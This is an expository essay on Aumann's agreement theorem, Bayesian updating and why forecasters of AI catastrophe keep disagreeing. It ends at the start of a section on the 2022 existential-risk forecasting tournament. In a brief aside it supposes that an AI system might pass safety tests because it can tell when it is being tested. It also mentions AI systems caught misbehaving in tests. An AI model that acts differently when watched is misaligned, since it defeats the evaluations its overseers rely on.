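# Whether shared evidence makes forecasts about AI converge

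## What the agreement theorem proves

Forecasts about the long-term effects of artificial intelligence differ widely, and they often still differ after the forecasters compare their reasons. In 2023, a group who doubted that AI threatens humanity and a group who feared that it does spent two months working through the same questions together. The largest question was the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. At the end, the first group's median estimate was 0.12% and the second group's was 20%.

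In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that a gap like that is impossible between ideally rational people, given some conditions that sound mild. Roughly, if two such people start from the same assumptions and know each other's estimates, those estimates must be the same, however different the evidence each person has seen. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have argued ever since about the theorem's relevance to actual disagreements.

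### Probability, evidence and common knowledge

In Aumann's theorem a probability is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a person expects something. A prior is the probability she gives to a claim before seeing a piece of evidence. A posterior is the probability she gives to it after taking that evidence into account. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other, and it is easiest to use with odds (a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4):

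posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Say a woman goes to bed thinking there is a 20% chance of rain overnight, and in the morning the street is wet. Rain would certainly have wet it, but a cleaning truck also wets it on one dry night in four, so a wet street is four times as probable with rain as without. She multiplies her original odds of 1 to 4 by four, which gives 4 to 4, or a 50% chance that it rained. Someone who always revises this way is a Bayesian.

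*Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* presents the same rule in another way, which the proof below relies on. Each way the world might be has a probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. When someone learns something, they cross out the possibilities it excludes and scale up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1 again.

The theorem requires common knowledge, which is a stronger condition than everyone knowing the same thing. Suppose two colleagues each hear privately that their office will close on Friday. Both know it, but neither knows that the other knows. If their manager then announces the closure with both of them in the room, each sees the other hear it. Now each knows that the other knows, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. They learn nothing new about the office from the announcement, only about what the other knows.

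### The theorem and its proof

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge between them, then those posteriors are equal. Neither person needs to know what evidence the other has.

The proof starts from a set of "states of the world". Each state is a complete description of how things might be, and exactly one is true. The common prior gives every state a probability. A person's information is a partition, which divides the states into cells. She can tell which cell contains the true state but cannot tell the states within that cell apart.

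Suppose there are nine equally likely states, and two people, A and B, are estimating the probability of the event that the true state is 3 or 4. In any cell, a person's estimate is the share of that cell's states that are in the event.

| Person | Cells, with the person's estimate in each |
|---|---|
| A | {1,2,3}: 1/3; {4,5,6}: 1/3; {7,8,9}: 0 |
| B | {1,2,3,4}: 1/2; {5,6,7,8}: 0; {9}: 0 |

The states can be grouped into the smallest blocks such that every cell of A's or B's partition lies entirely inside one block. These blocks form the finest partition that is coarser than both, and the block containing the true state determines what is common knowledge between A and B. If the true state is 1, A cannot rule out 3, and he knows that in state 3 B could not rule out 4. In state 4, A could not rule out 5 or 6. In those states B could not rule out 7 or 8, and in those A could not rule out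 9. Each step adds a layer of "A thinks that B may think that A may think". A fact is common knowledge only if it holds in every state that such a chain can reach. Here the chain reaches all nine states, so at the outset only facts true in all nine are common knowledge.

Let P be the block that contains the true state, and suppose it is common knowledge that A's posterior is some number *q*. Then A's posterior must be *q* in each of A's cells inside P, since otherwise the chain would reach a state where it was different. These cells fill P without overlapping, so the probability of the event given P is *q*. The same reasoning applies to B's posterior, because B's cells also fill P. Both posteriors equal the probability of the event given P, so they equal each other.

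A school timetable works the same way. If girls make up 40% of every morning class, they make up 40% of the school. The afternoon classes may group the pupils differently, but if the share of girls is the same in all of them, it must also be 40%.

The theorem requires the estimates to be common knowledge, which is a stronger condition than A and B each knowing the other's estimate. In the nine-state example with true state 1, A knows that B is in the cell {1,2,3,4}, so he knows her estimate is 1/2. B cannot tell whether A is in {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}, but his estimate is 1/3 in both, so she knows it too. Their estimates differ even though each knows the other's and neither has made a mistake. This is possible because B does not know that A knows her estimate. For all she knows, the state is 4, and in that case A would not know whether her estimate was 1/2 or 0. Aumann made the same point with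 four states and estimates of 1/2 and 1/3.

### Reaching agreement by stating estimates

Two people who merely know each other's estimates can make them common knowledge by talking, without mentioning their evidence. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that if two people share a prior and have finite partitions, they will reach the same estimate by announcing their estimates in turn and revising as they listen.

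When the true state is 1, A first says 1/3. He would have said 0 in states 7, 8 and 9, so everyone can now rule those out, and everyone knows that everyone has. B already knew the state was not one of these, and she says 1/2. She would have said 0 in states 5 and 6, so everyone can rule those out too. A had already ruled them out, since he knew from the start that the state was 1, 2 or 3.

Then A says 1/3 again, and B changes her estimate. If A had been in the cell {4,5,6}, he would have worked out from B's answer that the state was 4 and raised his estimate to 1. He did not, so B can rule out 4. That leaves her with {1,2,3}, and she moves to 1/3. A's repetition was the only remark in the conversation that narrowed down the state for either of them, although to an onlooker it would seem that A was being stubborn and B had given in.

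Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two ideal reasoners can repeat the same conflicting estimates to each other for any finite number of steps before they agree. So they may still be learning from each other even when their estimates have not changed for a long time.

Each person is inferring the other's hidden evidence rather than bargaining towards a middle figure. Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely beforehand. Two people each toss it once in private, and one gets heads and the other tails. Their estimates for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. Once they exchange these, each can work out the other's toss, and both move to 1/2. In a second case, each makes four tosses, with three heads for one person and one for the other, and neither knows how many tosses the other had. The estimates are again 2/3 and 1/3, but an estimate of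 2/3 could now rest on one toss or many, so each person may reasonably lean towards their own observations at first. They have to keep exchanging revised estimates, and the theorem guarantees only that they will not stop until the estimates are equal.

In the nine-state example, A and B would also have reached 1/3 by sharing all their information, but agreement does not always produce the same answer as full sharing. A review of the 1982 paper, also titled *We Can't Disagree Forever*, gives an example with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and consider the chance that the two results match. Both say 1/6 before rolling and still say 1/6 afterwards, whatever they rolled. This is common knowledge, so they fully agree. Yet if they told each other their rolls, the probability would become 0 or 1, because each roll helps predict a match only when combined with the other. *Agreement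 Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) finds that agreement does bring accuracy in the opposite situation, where a piece of information adds less the more one already has.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also proved that cases like the dice are rare. With probability 1, one step of the exchange gives the two people the answer they would reach by pooling all their information. If the dice are even slightly uneven, each roll leads to a slightly different estimate, and the listener can work out the roll from the estimate. But this requires a listener who can tell 16.7% from 16.8% and knows what the difference means, and human forecasters give round numbers.

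The review gives another example relevant to people who have read the same material. A coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that lands tails 90% of the time. It is flipped twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the two flips, chosen at random, and neither knows which one the other saw. Both see heads, so both put the probability that the coin favors heads at 90%. When Benjamin hears Abigail's estimate, he should raise his own to about 94%, because she may have seen a different flip. The right pooled estimate is 90% if they saw the same flip and about 99% if they saw different ones. How much a matching opinion should raise someone's confidence depends on how much the two people's evidence overlaps.

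### How much talk agreement takes

In *The Complexity of Agreement*, which circulated in 2004 and appeared in 2005, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proved that a lack of time to trade estimates does not explain why honest people disagree. When he began work on the question, he believed that it did.

Aaronson's result concerns approximate agreement, which two people reach when their estimates lie within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, as judged by their shared prior. They need at most 1/(δε²) messages to get there. That is 1,000 messages if ε and δ are both one tenth, and a million if both are one hundredth. The bound is the same whether each person knows ten facts or ten billion. Each message can be just "high", "low" or "medium", describing how the speaker's estimate compares with that of a listener who has heard the whole conversation so far but has no evidence of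 his own. Using such short messages raises the bound only by a constant factor.

When Alice announces her estimate, Bob forms a new one from whatever hers conveyed and everything he already knew. The average of his squared estimate (over all states, weighted by the prior) therefore exceeds the average of her squared estimate by exactly the average squared gap between the two. As long as the gap is larger than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises this average by more than δε². The average cannot exceed 1, because no estimate does, so the gap can stay that large for at most 1/(δε²) messages.

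This rests on an odd feature of Bayesian conversation, which Aaronson credits to the economist Robin Hanson. Suppose Bob gives useful quantum computers by 2050 a 5% chance, and Alice answers that she gives them 90%. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average, rather than 10% or 15%. He might say 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but she cannot predict whether he will land above or below her number. Real people can nearly always predict this, because they correctly expect the other person to stay on the same side as before.

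So little communication is enough because the two people need only agree with each other. To work out an arbitrary quantity that depends on everything they know between them, they would generally have to exchange about as much as they know. Agreement also guarantees less, because if their shared prior is badly wrong about the world, they can converge on a bad answer or fail to converge as fast as they expected.

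Reaching agreement also takes computation, since in principle each person has to consider every state the other might be in and what the other would have said in each. Aaronson found a procedure that imitates ideal Bayesians closely enough that nobody could tell the difference from the transcript. Its running time does not grow with the amount the two people know, but it does grow exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). With ε and δ at one tenth, that exponent is on the order of a billion, and Aaronson calls the procedure impractical.

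### Which conditions matter

The theorem requires two people to have a common prior, meaning they would hold the same probabilities if they had the same information. Both must update as Bayesians, and their estimates must be common knowledge. If they exchange estimates in conversation, they must also be honest and trust each other to be honest.

No two people meet all these conditions exactly, so it matters how much the result weakens when they only come close. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson (2004) reviewed the literature and found that most of the conditions can be relaxed with little effect on the result. Two people don't need to know each other's exact estimates, only to be mutually aware that one is at least as high as the other. They don't need to be certain that they heard each other correctly or that both are sincere. If each gives such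 failures only a small probability, their estimates can differ only slightly. They can also be biased, as long as part of each mind treats the rest the way a sensible chief executive treats reports from unreliable subordinates, as data to correct.

Other writers are less sure that the theorem applies to everyday disputes. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered whether well-meaning parties who disagree about a risky project could rely on it. They called the assumption of identical priors problematic and added that whatever makes it hard to share data may also make it hard to turn honest estimates into common knowledge. Aumann noted in the original paper that people can respect each other's intelligence and still suspect each other of systematic errors in working out a posterior, of the kind that the psychologists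 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had documented.

The common prior is the exception to this robustness. Cowen and Hanson agree that the theorem fails outright without it, because two perfect Bayesians with different priors can share everything they know and still reach different estimates.

### Is lasting disagreement dishonest?

Cowen and Hanson nevertheless argued that ordinary disputes tend to be dishonest. To call a disagreement irrational, they would first have had to settle which differences in priors are rational, which nobody has done. So they asked instead whether people who disagree meet the standards they apply to others. They call a dispute dishonest when it arises mainly because people fail to meet those standards. This covers self-deception as well as lying, and they think self-deception is much more common.

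Cowen and Hanson take their evidence from how people criticize each other. Nearly everyone objects to beliefs that flatter the believer without good grounds, yet nearly everyone seems to have some. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. John might start out assuming that he reasons better than Mary, and Mary might assume the reverse, though each would reject that assumption in the other. Any chance difference in how each first encountered a topic can then become a permanent disagreement.

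Cowen and Hanson added a rough calculation. Suppose that, among two billion people, one in ten thousand honestly seeks the truth and abides by these standards, and that each person has a hundred conversations long enough for two such truth-seekers to recognize each other. About a thousand pairs should then no longer disagree on anything where self-flattery could play a part. Cowen and Hanson knew of no such pairs, except among cult members and fans. They concluded that such truth-seekers must be extremely rare or unable to recognize one another, and that typical disagreement is dishonest.

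The calculation is only as good as its inputs, and people who agree about everything are easy to overlook. The larger weakness is that self-favoring priors are only one kind of prior difference. Cowen and Hanson allow for honest disagreement when people's starting attitudes differ in ways that flatter nobody. Beliefs about how often new technologies turn out to be disastrous may well differ in this way.

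### The dispute over the common prior

The standard reply to this argument is that rationality does not require a common prior. A person can be perfectly consistent, and update perfectly on everything she learns, from any number of starting points. The opposing view, which goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, is that differences in probability should come only from differences in information. Economists use a theory of choice, due to the statistician Leonard Savage, that derives both a person's utilities and her probabilities from her own choices. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why they then accept that utilities are personal but not that probabilities are.

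Defenders of the common prior have a good answer to the casual claim that people's priors can simply differ. Most people who allow priors to differ between persons do not allow one person's prior to differ between Monday and Tuesday, and it is not obvious why the two cases should be treated differently. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, extended the argument to where priors come from. Something caused each person to have the prior she has, whether genes, upbringing or accident. If she thinks that this process was no better at tracking the truth than the one that produced someone else's prior, she has no grounds for trusting her own more. Anyone who keeps a distinctive prior therefore needs to explain why hers came from a better source.

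After showing that neither time nor communication prevents agreement, Aaronson rejected the assumption of a common prior. He wrote that five-year-olds who go to Sunday school are plainly not updating a shared prior over all possible religions. He also found nothing that would determine what the common prior is. Physics and biology do not supply one, and proposals to derive it from logic, such as favoring whatever a short computer program can generate, depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language. He concluded only that more than one prior may be rational, not that all priors are equally good. He replied to Hanson that a person can calculate what she would believe under someone else's prior without being able to make herself believe it.

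Hanson's argument challenges people who have never asked where their priors came from. But it does not establish which prior they should share, and until something does, Aaronson and Morris seem to have the better case that honest Bayesians can differ. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* warns against concluding that anything can happen when priors differ, and Bayes' rule alone supports this warning. If two people assign the same likelihood ratio to every piece of evidence, each piece multiplies both their odds by the same number, so the ratio between their odds never changes. To end at 0.12% and 20%, they would have had to start with odds about 200 times apart.

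## Why people with the same evidence can still disagree

### Different priors

The gap between two people's probabilities can change a lot even when the ratio between their odds stays fixed. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) quotes two estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI: 0.1% from a group of skeptics and 25% from a concerned group. In odds, these are 1 to 999 and 1 to 3. Suppose a member of each group learns something that both consider ten times as probable if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Both multiply their odds by ten, to 10 to 999 and 10 to 3, or about 1% and 77%. The gap between them grows from about 25 percentage points to 76, although they agree on how strong the evidence was.

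The same two priors give these results for shared evidence of other strengths:

| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Skeptic | Concerned forecaster | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.01% | 3.2% | 3.2 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.1% | 25% | 24.9 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 76.9% | 75.9 |
| 100 | 9.1% | 97.1% | 88.0 |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 99.7% | 49.7 |
| 100,000 | 99.0% | over 99.9% | 1.0 |

Alarming evidence widens the gap between the two people's probabilities until the evidence becomes overwhelming, while reassuring evidence closes most of the gap at once. Yet in every row, the concerned forecaster's odds are 333 times the skeptic's.

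This is easier to see in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because multiplying the odds becomes adding to their logarithm. In base 10, the two priors are about −3 and −0.5. A likelihood ratio of ten adds 1 to each, so they stay 2.5 apart. Both people move by the same amount on this scale, even when the gap between their percentages changes. A fall in that gap from 25 points to 3 may therefore mean only that good news arrived, not that either person has been persuaded by the other's reasoning.

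Dividing a person's odds after an event by her odds before it gives the likelihood ratio she acted on, which can show whether priors explain a disagreement. If two people's ratios match and their forecasts still differ, they already disagreed before the event. This method needs precise forecasts, because a skeptic who rounds to the nearest tenth of a percent could go from 0.05% to almost 0.15%, nearly tripling her odds, and report 0.1% both times.

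### When more data brings agreement

Different priors matter less and less if relevant data keep arriving. The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general version of this in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). Two people with different priors watch the same endless sequence of events and revise their forecasts of the rest of it. Their forecasts will converge if they agree on which events are possible, as Miller and Sanchirico put the condition in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (1996). Neither may give zero probability to something the other thinks could happen. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains that the two people come to agree about the entire future path of the sequence, not just the next event.

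For example, suppose Ann and Ben are forecasting tosses of a coin whose bias they don't know. Ann begins as if she had already seen one head in ten tosses, and Ben as if he had seen nine in ten, so they put the chance of heads on the first toss at 10% and 90%. After they have watched *n* tosses together, their forecasts differ by 8/(10 + *n*), however many of those tosses were heads. The gap is 10 percentage points after 70 tosses and 1 point after 790.

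Forecasters of an existential catastrophe have nothing like those 790 tosses. Such a catastrophe happens once or not at all, and a forecast for 2100 may take decades to resolve. Lohn points out that new existential risks have no history of repeated events to draw on. The theorem also describes what happens as the amount of data grows without limit, and gives no general bound on how far apart two people will be after any particular amount. Forecasters can collect plenty of data on related matters, such as how AI systems score on tests. That data should bring them closer together on next year's scores, but they could still disagree about catastrophe.

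With so little data, people may also mean different things by the number they give. Lohn imagines someone who has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. She might put the probability of a star at 1/3, based on the sides she has seen. If she reports only how strongly the evidence supports a star, she will say 1/6, because she knows of one star on six sides. If she reports how far a star remains plausible, she will say 4/6, because only two sides are definitely blank. So two people with the same knowledge of the die could appear to disagree by a factor of four. Lohn suggests asking forecasters separately how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen and how certain they are that it will not, and treating whatever remains as ignorance.

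### Doubt about what the evidence means

*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) proves that two Bayesians can watch the same signals forever and still disagree widely if each is slightly unsure how the signals relate to the truth.

In their main example, with numbers added, Clara and David watch an endless series of tests that bear on some claim. Clara's prior for the claim is 1/3 and David's is 2/3. Clara is almost sure the tests come out positive 70% of the time if the claim is true and 30% if it is false, within half a percentage point. David is almost sure the figures are 72% and 28%, with the same margin. Each also gives a tiny probability to the tests being meaningless, in which case the share of positives could be anything.

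Suppose the share settles at 70%. Clara sees what she expected and becomes nearly certain that the claim is true. David expected 72% or 28%, and after enough tests he can no longer attribute the difference to chance. His only remaining explanation is that the tests are meaningless, so he returns to his prior of 2/3. If the share settles at 72%, David becomes nearly certain and Clara returns to 1/3. If it settles at 50%, both return to their priors. Wherever it settles, they end up at least about 1/3 apart.

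Both can work this out before the first test. Clara is nearly certain that she will learn the truth and David will not, and David is nearly certain of the reverse. This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's result, because Clara and David agree about what future tests will show and disagree only about the claim.

David discards a lot of data over two percentage points, but it can be sensible to discard a source because it reports too much. Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with inspectors who look for a secret nuclear weapons program. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence of a program, and residue at three sites looks conclusive. But if the inspectors find residue everywhere in the country, they should start to suspect their instruments. Safety tests of an AI system raise a similar problem, because a thousand flawless results might mean that the system is safe or that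 it can tell when someone is testing it.

For every model in which people would otherwise agree, Acemoglu and colleagues construct a vanishingly small doubt that prevents agreement, but not every small doubt does so. In the family of cases they examine most closely, the outcome depends on how quickly the probability each person assigns to a share falls as that share gets further from the one they expect. Agreement is fragile if the probability falls slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, and survives if it falls as fast as in a normal distribution. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that two people with very small doubts can hold similar views for a long time before they diverge, so a period of agreement may not last.

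In this kind of disagreement, two people make similar predictions about the next results, but when the results come in, one changes her mind and the other stops trusting the source.

### Moving apart on the same fact

Clara and David fail to converge, but other pairs of people move in opposite directions after learning the same fact. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed that Bayes' rule sometimes requires this divergence, which psychologists have often treated as clear evidence of irrationality.

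In one example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith has the white pieces and Bob thinks Jones does, so Alice concludes that Smith is the stronger player and Bob concludes that Jones is.

Jern and colleagues worked out when the same evidence can move two people's beliefs in opposite directions, assuming the two agree on how everything in a situation is connected and differ only in their priors. If their background beliefs affect the evidence only through the hypothesis, they must move in the same direction. They can move in opposite directions only if some background belief, such as who is playing white in a chess game, affects what the evidence means. In that case, they may also move toward each other. So anyone who accepts that background beliefs can rationally bring two people's views closer together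 must also accept that they can rationally drive them further apart.

In the best-known experiment on the subject, which Lord, Ross and Lepper published in 1979, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Each side came away more convinced of its original view. Jern and colleagues suggest that the participants may have believed that most experts disagreed with them and that researchers tend to find what they expect.

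Suppose Alice and Bob read the same two studies, one finding that the death penalty deters crime and the other finding that it does not. Alice is 80% confident that it deters crime and 80% confident that most experts think it does not. Bob is 80% confident of the opposite on both questions. Both assume that a study gets the correct result 90% of the time if most experts are right, but only 50% of the time if they are wrong, because the experts' bias affects the results. Conflicting studies are more likely in the second case, so they are evidence that most experts are wrong. Alice thinks most experts probably disagree with her, so her confidence that the death penalty deters crime rises from 80% to about 88%. By the same reasoning, Bob's falls from 20% to about 12%.

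In an experiment by the psychologist Scott Plous (1991), supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same description of a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. Supporters became surer that nuclear power is safe, and opponents became surer that it is not. Jern and colleagues think the two groups may have had different ideas of what a safe plant is like. Someone who expects even safe plants to break down now and then can take a contained breakdown as evidence that the safeguards work, while someone who expects safe plants to hardly ever break down can take it as evidence that this one was not safe. When developers catch an AI system misbehaving in a test before it does harm, people can interpret the misbehavior in the same two ways.

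Jern and colleagues claim only that the results of these studies are consistent with participants reasoning this way. To see how unusual their examples were, they generated thousands of random cases in which background beliefs affected what the evidence meant. The two simulated people's beliefs moved apart in 5% to 12% of these cases. They also ran an experiment in which 417 people judged a patient's illness from two contradictory test results. In one version, Bayes' rule required people to become more confident in their first diagnosis. When the experimenters pointed out that the tests could not both be right, 43% did so, against 22% in a control version. Without that reminder, the most common response was to become less confident. People seem to follow Bayes' rule some of the time, so the rational explanation of the older studies is possible but not proven.

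Background beliefs of this kind are easier to detect before an event than after it. If each person says in advance what she would conclude from each possible outcome, an observer can spot any outcome that would move them in opposite directions and ask why. In the chess game, telling Alice and Bob who is playing white would resolve their disagreement.

### How much change a forecaster can expect

In a dispute about AI, each side may expect the other to give way as the evidence comes in. Bayes' rule limits how much change a person can expect in her own forecast. Let X be the event she is forecasting, and let E₁, E₂ and so on be the different things she might learn. Then

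P(X) = P(E₁) × P(X given E₁) + P(E₂) × P(X given E₂) + …

The left side is her probability today. The right side is the average of the probabilities she might later hold, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. So her expected future probability equals her present one.

If a skeptic's probability is 0.1%, the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by their likelihood, should also be 0.1%. If *q* is the chance that she will later be at 1% or higher, those cases add at least *q* × 1% to the average. The remaining cases cannot add less than zero, so *q* can be at most 10%. The same limit applies to the chance that she ever reaches 1%, because the average would still be 0.1% if she stopped updating the first time she did. In general, nobody should think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that their probability will ever rise *x*-fold.

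The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this limit to AI in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He noticed that people became much more worried each time a better AI system came out, even when they had expected the improvement. Suppose someone is 80% sure that the next system will be alarmingly capable, and would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not. Her probability of catastrophe should already be 42%. If she says 10% today because the danger does not feel real yet, her forecasts are inconsistent. Carlsmith had made this kind of mistake himself. He had published a 5% estimate for a catastrophe by 2070, along with a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then. Together these implied that he would put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8% once such systems existed, and on reflection he expected to put it higher.

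The limit applies to the average change, so a person can still often predict the direction. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. She can be 99% sure that her confidence will rise. This is consistent with the limit because the likely rise is only one point and the unlikely fall is 99 points, so the average change, weighted by probability, is zero.

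This is why small changes in a skeptic's forecast do not prove that she is stubborn. Suppose her forecast is 0.1%, and she thinks there is a 1% chance that evidence in the next two years will raise it to 5%. Her possible future forecasts must average 0.1%, so she must expect to drop to about 0.05% if that evidence doesn't arrive. She is therefore 99% sure that her forecast will move by only about 0.05 percentage points. Anyone who checks on her after two years will probably find her almost where she was, just as they would if she had ignored all the evidence.

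In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) propose a statistical test of whether people update their beliefs as Bayesians would. They measure a person's movement by adding up the squares of the changes in her probability. For a Bayesian who eventually learns the answer, the expected total is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is her starting probability. That is about 0.19 for someone at 25% and 0.001 for someone at 0.1%, so the concerned forecaster should expect nearly 190 times as much movement as the skeptic. Augenblick and Rabin show that a series of very small changes by one person can never rule out that she is a Bayesian. When they applied the test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found that the forecasters' beliefs moved on average 20% more than their gains in certainty justified.

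People are also right to change their forecasts only slightly when both sides expected what happened. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers two theories about Russia's president, Vladimir Putin. In one, each new type of weapon that the West gives Ukraine carries a 2% chance that he launches a nuclear weapon, and in the other that chance is zero. Someone who thinks the theories equally likely, and then sees three new types delivered without a nuclear launch, should lower the probability of the first theory only from 50% to 48.5%. Similarly, a few uneventful years are weak evidence against an AI catastrophe if the people who fear one did not expect it in those years.

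### Whether to move toward an equal

So far, we have assumed that people learn from evidence about the world but not from each other's opinions. Aumann's theorem implies that people with a common prior must agree once their opinions are common knowledge. Philosophers have asked more generally how much weight someone should give another person's opinion. They usually discuss epistemic peers, meaning two people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it.

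David Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes friends who split a restaurant bill. One calculates in her head that each person owes $43, and another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen thinks the first should become much less confident in $43, and about equally confident in $45. Adam Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that peers should always give each other's judgments equal weight. He gives the example of two friends who judge a series of close horse races and never learn the official results. If one of them trusted her own verdict more whenever they disagreed, she could conclude from the disagreements alone that she was the better judge, which Elga considers absurd.

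Thomas Kelly, in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), objects that the view that peers who disagree should average their estimates leaves out the evidence itself. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 10%. One forecaster reasons well and arrives at 10%, and the other makes a mistake and arrives at 50%. If both move to 30%, the first gives up a correct answer because of the other's mistake. Kelly later accepted that a peer's opinion is some evidence, to be weighed with the rest, but still denied that peers must always average their estimates.

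Christensen and Elga are convincing about the restaurant bill, where the friends know each other's record at arithmetic, but nobody has a record of forecasting existential catastrophes. Elga saw that his rule has less force in such disputes. People who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many related moral and factual questions, so each has reasons to think the other's judgment is worse. Similarly, someone who expects AI to stay controllable may think a pessimist is wrong about how AI systems learn, how companies behave and how fast technology spreads. She can accept Elga's rule and still keep her forecast, because she does not regard the pessimist as a peer.

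Giving two estimates equal weight is also ambiguous when they are far apart. The average of 0.1% and 25% is about 12.6%, but averaging their log-odds gives about 1.8%, so two people who agree to weight their estimates equally could still differ by a factor of seven.

Hanson asks people to justify the source of their priors, and this applies to both the skeptic and the pessimist about AI. He imagines two astronomers with the same data who attribute their disagreement about whether the universe is finite to different priors. To be consistent, he argues, each must believe that his own prior would have been different if the universe were different, and that the other's prior has no such link to the truth, except insofar as it resembles his own. Genes could not provide that link, because a brother and sister who inherit different tendencies toward optimism do so by chance, whatever the size of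 the universe. Likewise, if forecasts of AI catastrophe turned out to follow people's general cheerfulness or gloom, both sides would have a reason to trust their priors less, although they could not tell from this alone which probability to adopt.

One can measure how much people trust the other side's judgment by showing them its estimates before they hear any arguments. Any change they then make to their own estimates reflects that trust. If they change their estimates only after hearing the arguments, they were learning about the subject.

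### Motivated reasoning

One explanation is that people believe what they want to believe, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. A researcher whose career depends on AI being dangerous may accept evidence of danger too readily, and an investor whose money depends on AI being safe may do the same with evidence of safety.

Lord, Ross and Lepper's experiment was long a leading demonstration that people can disagree over the same evidence. Participants rated the quality of two studies, and supporters and opponents of the death penalty differed by around 2.5 points on a 17-point scale, each side preferring the study that supported its view. Such a preference can be reasonable. Lord, Ross and Lepper accepted that it is reasonable to doubt a study more when its conclusion is implausible, such as that a herb cures cancer. They objected to participants then using the evidence they had discounted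 to strengthen the belief that had led them to discount it. Jern and colleagues reply that a Bayesian may do this. In their medical experiment, someone who dismisses the less likely test result as an error is left with one result in favor of her first diagnosis, and should become more confident in it.

The political scientist John Bullock argued that disagreement among partisans is never clear evidence of bias, because Bayesians can learn without coming to agree. He found that people's reactions to new information were surprisingly close to the Bayesian ideal.

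Later experiments also cast doubt on how often people react against evidence. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that some conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction, which they called a backfire effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and could not reliably produce the effect. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, and found that people on both sides generally moved in the direction of the information they received. Different priors would produce this parallel movement even without motivated reasoning.

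These results count against the strongest claims about motivated reasoning, but people could still change their views in the right direction by too little. Motive is only one possible cause of that. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. A forecaster who barely responds to a major discovery may be making this ordinary mistake rather than protecting a belief.

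A change of opinion that someone could have predicted is a better sign of faulty reasoning than divergence alone. On the standard Bayesian account, anyone who expects, on average, to be more worried about AI in a year should be more worried now. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that models like those of Jern and colleagues allow two people to move apart but do not allow either of them to foresee, on average, which way she will go. Yet people do foresee it, for example when they choose to live or study among others who share a political outlook. Dorst thinks that this can still be rational and that the standard account needs to change.

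The same rule can test both sides before the evidence arrives. If seeing a result would raise a person's estimate, not seeing it must lower that estimate, at least slightly. Carlsmith recalls hearing someone worried about AI say in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. A skeptic who treats every failure of an AI system as reassuring and every success as irrelevant makes the same mistake in the other direction.

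## The 2022 tournament on existential risk

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where they forecast threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, led by the economist Ezra Karger, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and Josh Rosenberg, organized the tournament and offered prizes for good arguments. At the end, the median AI expert still thought human extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did.

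### How the tournament worked

Eighty-nine participants were superforecasters, generalists who had made unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. They had earned that record on questions whose answers would be known within a year or two, such as who would win a foreign election. The other 80 participants were experts: 32 in AI, 12 in biological threats, 12 in nuclear weapons, 9 in climate change and 15 in long-run risks generally.

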